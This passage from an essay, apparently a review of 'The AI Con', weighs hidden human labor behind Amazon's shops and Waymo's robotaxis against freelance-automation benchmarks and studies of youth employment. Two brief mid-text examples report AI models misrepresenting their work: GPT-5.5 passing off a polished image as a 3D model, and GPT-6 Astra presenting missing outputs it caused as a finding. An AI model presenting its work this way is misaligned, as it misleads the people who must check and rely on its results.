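| Label pictures or rate answers during development | The finished system would still run, but improving it would be harder | ImageNet |
| Help when the machine asks | The service would run until it met something it couldn't handle | Waymo's driverless taxis |
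| Do the task themselves | The service would stop | The cameras watched from Madagascar |

Only the bottom row is fauxtomation in the full sense. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers take what they want and leave without stopping at a till, are harder to classify. Bender writes that workers in India were handling the payment system, and cites a 2024 *Business Insider* article with a headline about hundreds of them "watching you shop". The Information had reported that people reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying the workers mainly labeled footage to improve the software and checked only a small minority of visits.

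If The Information was right, people on another continent were doing a large part of the cashier's job. If Amazon was right, the shops belong in the table's first two rows. Customers had no way of knowing which account was true, and Bender's objection to the secrecy holds in both cases.

Williams and Miceli also cite a survey of 2,830 European start-ups in which 40 percent of the supposed AI companies showed no evidence of using AI. They take this as a sign of how often companies pass off human labor as AI. But a start-up without AI may just be selling ordinary software as AI, which would support Bender and Hanna's point about marketing better than the one about hidden workers.

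### Who drives a driverless taxi

Bender lists "self-driving cars in the US remotely operated as needed by workers in Mexico" among her examples of fauxtomation. Her source is a 2023 CNBC article about Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's cars needed human assistance every four to five miles. Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, puts Cruise's staffing at 1.5 workers per car. That is high for a driverless taxi service, and Bender's description was a reasonable warning about Cruise.

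It fits Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, much less well. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its remote assistance staff at about 70 on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond when a car requests help, and the car can reject their advice. Their shifts total 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including the time staff spend waiting for requests. The cars drive about ten miles per ride, counting empty trips.

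That calculation limits how long people help but not how often, since two minutes leaves room for several quick answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* covers seven driverless-vehicle companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas and don't need an American driver's license. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo told Markey that its staff had never driven a car remotely on American roads, though some could move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour.

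Occasional help can still matter a great deal. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

The cars' safety record is nevertheless strong. Through June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco.

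Remote workers can do little to prevent sudden collisions. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from a car to Waymo's overseas staff, and the same time to return. A person also needs time to react, so if a child runs into the road, the software has to brake.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had serious trouble. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California pulled the cars off its freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

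People also look after the cars between rides. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots for *Bay Area Current*, a left-wing publication openly hostile to the company. The contractor's duties include cleaning up feces. Taxi drivers may also have to clean their cars, but their job includes driving.

### Exploited workers and capable machines

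Hidden labor is sometimes evidence that a machine doesn't work. If people in Madagascar are watching a camera's footage, the camera isn't intelligent. But the use of human labor to develop a system doesn't show that the system fails. Graham compares AI with coffee and shoes, whose buyers at least have some idea of the plantation or sweatshop they came from. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that poor working conditions don't imply a poor product, since a sweatshop can make good shoes.

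Bender and Hanna need one argument about how the industry treats people and another about what its products can do, and evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second. Waymo depends on remote advisers and depot workers, who may have bad jobs. But 3,000 ordinary taxis on the road need 3,000 drivers at a time, while Waymo has about 70 people on call.

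## What the evidence on jobs, pay and AI capability shows

Driverless taxis are fairly easy to judge, because anyone can count the cars, the staff and the crashes. Office and creative work is harder to judge. The closest thing to a direct test is the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) attempt projects that human freelancers have already completed.

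### Can AI do a freelancer's work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The researchers got most of them by paying freelancers on the platform Upwork for past work, at an average of $41 a sample. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compared each agent's version of a project with the professional's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

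In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt or empty files and a video that ran for about eight seconds instead of the required eight minutes. Bender and Hanna had published their book five months earlier, and on this evidence they were right to doubt that AI could replace such workers at the time.

The best score has since risen very quickly.

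| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model that the company released on November 9.

Some of the rise is due to agents having more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their drafts. But the testers had already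 extended the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent, so time and tools can't explain most of the rise. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which reached 17.9 percent.

At Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3 percent, most attempts still fail, and someone has to check the work to find the failures. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Excluding the cost of checking, an employer who spent the full $150 on every attempt and discarded the failures would pay about $950 for each acceptable project, more than the professionals' average of $633. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's pass rate, the employer would pay about $363.

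Checking AI work can be difficult. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human graders, the judge overestimated the newest models' pass rates by a factor of two to three. The human graders took 11 minutes per project on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which an ordinary client doesn't have.

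These scores seriously weaken the first step in Bender and Hanna's argument, that AI can't do the whole of the jobs it is supposed to replace. A freelancer who sells product renderings is paid for a finished rendering, so an agent that produces an acceptable one has done the whole job. Long projects aren't especially protected from automation either, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were no lower on projects that took humans longer.

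Bender and Hanna warn about gig work, and the index tests the kind of gig that has a complete written brief, a fixed price and no colleagues. People who lose a salaried job and turn to freelancing may therefore compete with AI more directly than they did before.

### Why a finished project isn't a whole job

Most people's work doesn't arrive as a complete brief. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and output that graders couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham point out that the remaining projects lean heavily toward multimedia. They wouldn't take even a very high score as proof that AI could replace a profession. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

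In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on regular tasks from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

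In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then mistook the missing answers for a finding about those models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

Newer models have not changed the overall result. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of six models met the employee standard. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School and greatly admires Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that in most jobs "using a computer" is only one of many tasks.

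So Bender and Hanna's premise still holds for many salaried jobs, as does their claim that people must repair what AI produces. But the premise holds for fewer tasks than it used to. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could automate their tasks, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

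They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent. This is good evidence for Bender and Hanna, and against the claim that AI has already put masses of people out of work.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while growing about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

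The 19 percent is a relative decline, and about half of it comes from growth in other occupations, so it isn't the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. A photo caption in Jacobin describes an earlier result as a 16 percent fall "in just over a year", but that figure was also a relative decline, after adjustment for conditions at each firm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists them. AI probably contributed to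 the gap, but its share of the 19 percent is unknown.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same economists, offers a possible mechanism. Language models are good at using written knowledge, which is much of what a recent graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have knowledge gained through practice.

The details fit Bender and Hanna's slogan poorly. If AI mainly made jobs worse, we would expect pay to fall among people who still had jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment changed while base pay changed little. However, their pay measure excludes bonuses, and their sample excludes freelancers and part-time workers, the people most likely to have had the experience Bender and Hanna describe.

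### No visible effect in Denmark

In late 2023 and 2024, Danish researchers Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The survey covered 11 occupations often considered vulnerable, including accountants, software developers and customer-support specialists. The researchers linked the answers to administrative records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent (FlowingData, 2025).

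The chatbots didn't save much time, either. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reports a saving of 2.8 percent, about an hour in a standard 37-hour Danish week. Chatbots created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers.

These surveys predate the agents that now score well on the Remote Labor Index, so they are weak evidence about 2026. But Humlum and Vestergaard's update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), finds that most employers in exposed occupations have adopted chatbot initiatives and that workers report productivity benefits. It still finds no effect on earnings or hours for either individual workers or whole workplaces.

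The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. Both teams found little change for workers as a whole, and an average over all ages could easily hide a drop in hiring among people in their early twenties. Denmark is also more heavily unionized than the United States, with about two-thirds of employees belonging to a union. If employers use AI to bargain down pay, as Bender and Hanna believe, that should be harder in Denmark than almost anywhere else.

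That makes the Danish result less damaging to their argument than a similar finding from American freelancers would be. It still counts against a general claim that AI makes jobs worse, because millions of people may use these tools at work with no change in their pay.

### Layoffs that executives blame on AI

Bender and Hanna addressed job losses in *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that they recorded on August 10, two days before Stanford released the latest payroll results. They argue that chief executives who blame "AI innovation" for layoffs are drawing attention away from job discrimination and "gig-ification". Their material included a press release from the payments company Block, titled "From Hierarchy to Intelligence", and a report on a lawsuit over layoffs at Meta.

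Bender and Hanna are right not to take executives' word that AI is behind their layoffs. Admitting to investors that they hired too many people would be embarrassing, so executives have a reason to credit AI with making the company more efficient. Payroll data also give Bender and Hanna some support. If AI were causing a wave of layoffs, more young workers in exposed occupations should be leaving their employers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap comes mainly from reduced hiring.

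The same finding is a problem for Bender and Hanna. A company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to announce, and its executives don't have to explain the decision, so exposing false excuses for layoffs doesn't explain the drop in graduate hiring.

Gig work could explain some of the missing hires. If a firm gives a junior employee's tasks to freelancers, payroll records will show one fewer hire, just as they would if software had taken over the tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered outsourcing and found that the pattern broadly remained, so outsourcing is less likely to explain the whole gap. The pattern also doesn't look like Hanna's earlier prediction that employers would dismiss staff and hire them back for less, which would begin with a rise in departures.

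"AI caused the layoffs" can also mean different things. Software may have taken over the work, or managers may have believed that it would, as with the eating disorders helpline. The Meta lawsuit concerns a third possibility, the claim that AI rather than people made the decisions about layoffs. If so, software took over part of a manager's job, and the people it selected might have been doing work that no machine could do.

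To tell whether AI took jobs at a particular company or was just the excuse for cutting them, an outsider would need to know which tasks the software took over, whether the quality of the work held up, and whether the company later hired people to do the same thing under another job title. A press release is unlikely to contain any of this, and without it either explanation is a guess.

### Longer days and faster beginners

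A job can become worse without a change in pay. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Wei Jiang and three co-authors studied diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded how they spent their day. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The effect was stronger where AI made workers easier to monitor and where workers had little bargaining power.

This is probably the best statistical support for Bender and Hanna's view of work, and the part about bargaining power closely matches their book's argument. But the diaries stop about a year after ChatGPT's release, and Jiang and colleagues measured each occupation's exposure to AI, not whether a given person used it. Longer hours may also bring more pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in hours in Denmark, though they used recorded hours, which can miss work such as answering email in the evening.

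The main evidence on the other side comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. With its help, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

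This sounds like a better job for a nervous beginner. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI tools only produce bad drafts for people to clean up.

It is less clear whether the assistant is good for support workers in the long run. It had learned from past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to new agents. This made the best agents' skill less scarce, which is close to what Bender and Hanna mean by devaluation, even though the tool worked and the beginners liked the results. And if agents become 15 percent more productive while the number of customers stays the same, 87 agents can do the work that 100 did before.

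That may be why hiring of beginners can be weak even when a tool helps beginners most. Learning faster makes a beginner more valuable only if the company still wants to hire her.

### Critics who think replacement is the greater danger

Some reviewers found *The AI Con* one-sided, and that criticism is stronger now on AI capability than when the book appeared. An AI agent has completed two in five freelance projects to a professional standard, which a reader who knew AI only through the book's examples of failure would not expect.

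Garrison Lovely's criticism in Jacobin is more interesting because he shares much of Bender and Hanna's politics. Lovely traces the use of automation against workers back to Charles Babbage, the 19th-century designer of mechanical computers, who valued machines as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". He also says Amazon's workers feel watched at every moment. Bender and Hanna would agree with nearly all of this. But Lovely takes seriously the possibility that AI companies will build machines that can do everybody's job, and he thinks workers would then be in far more trouble.

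Some of his evidence would not persuade a skeptic. He cites a World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of large employers planned to cut staff because of automation by 2030, but employers who believed the hype would plan the same cuts. He also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Amodei's company sells AI, and nothing on that scale had happened by June 2026, although entry-level office workers are the group whose employment has fallen.

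Bender and Hanna have conceded little about AI's capabilities. In the August episode's roundup of bad AI news, they included a *Scientific American* article whose headline reported experts' claim that OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs "commit research misconduct". That may be a serious complaint about how the company treats other people's work, but misconduct doesn't make a proof wrong, and an employer deciding whether to hire a graduate will care mostly about whether the system gets the right answer.

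The dispute affects what workers should do. Bender and Hanna put their hopes in unions, whose power comes mainly from their members' ability to stop work that employers need. Hollywood's writers could hold out in 2023 because the studios had no other way to get usable scripts. If Bender and Hanna are right about the technology, other workers can do the same once they recognize that the threat to replace them is a bluff. If Lovely's fear comes true, a strike would do the employer very little harm, so workers would need to win protections while employers still depend on them.
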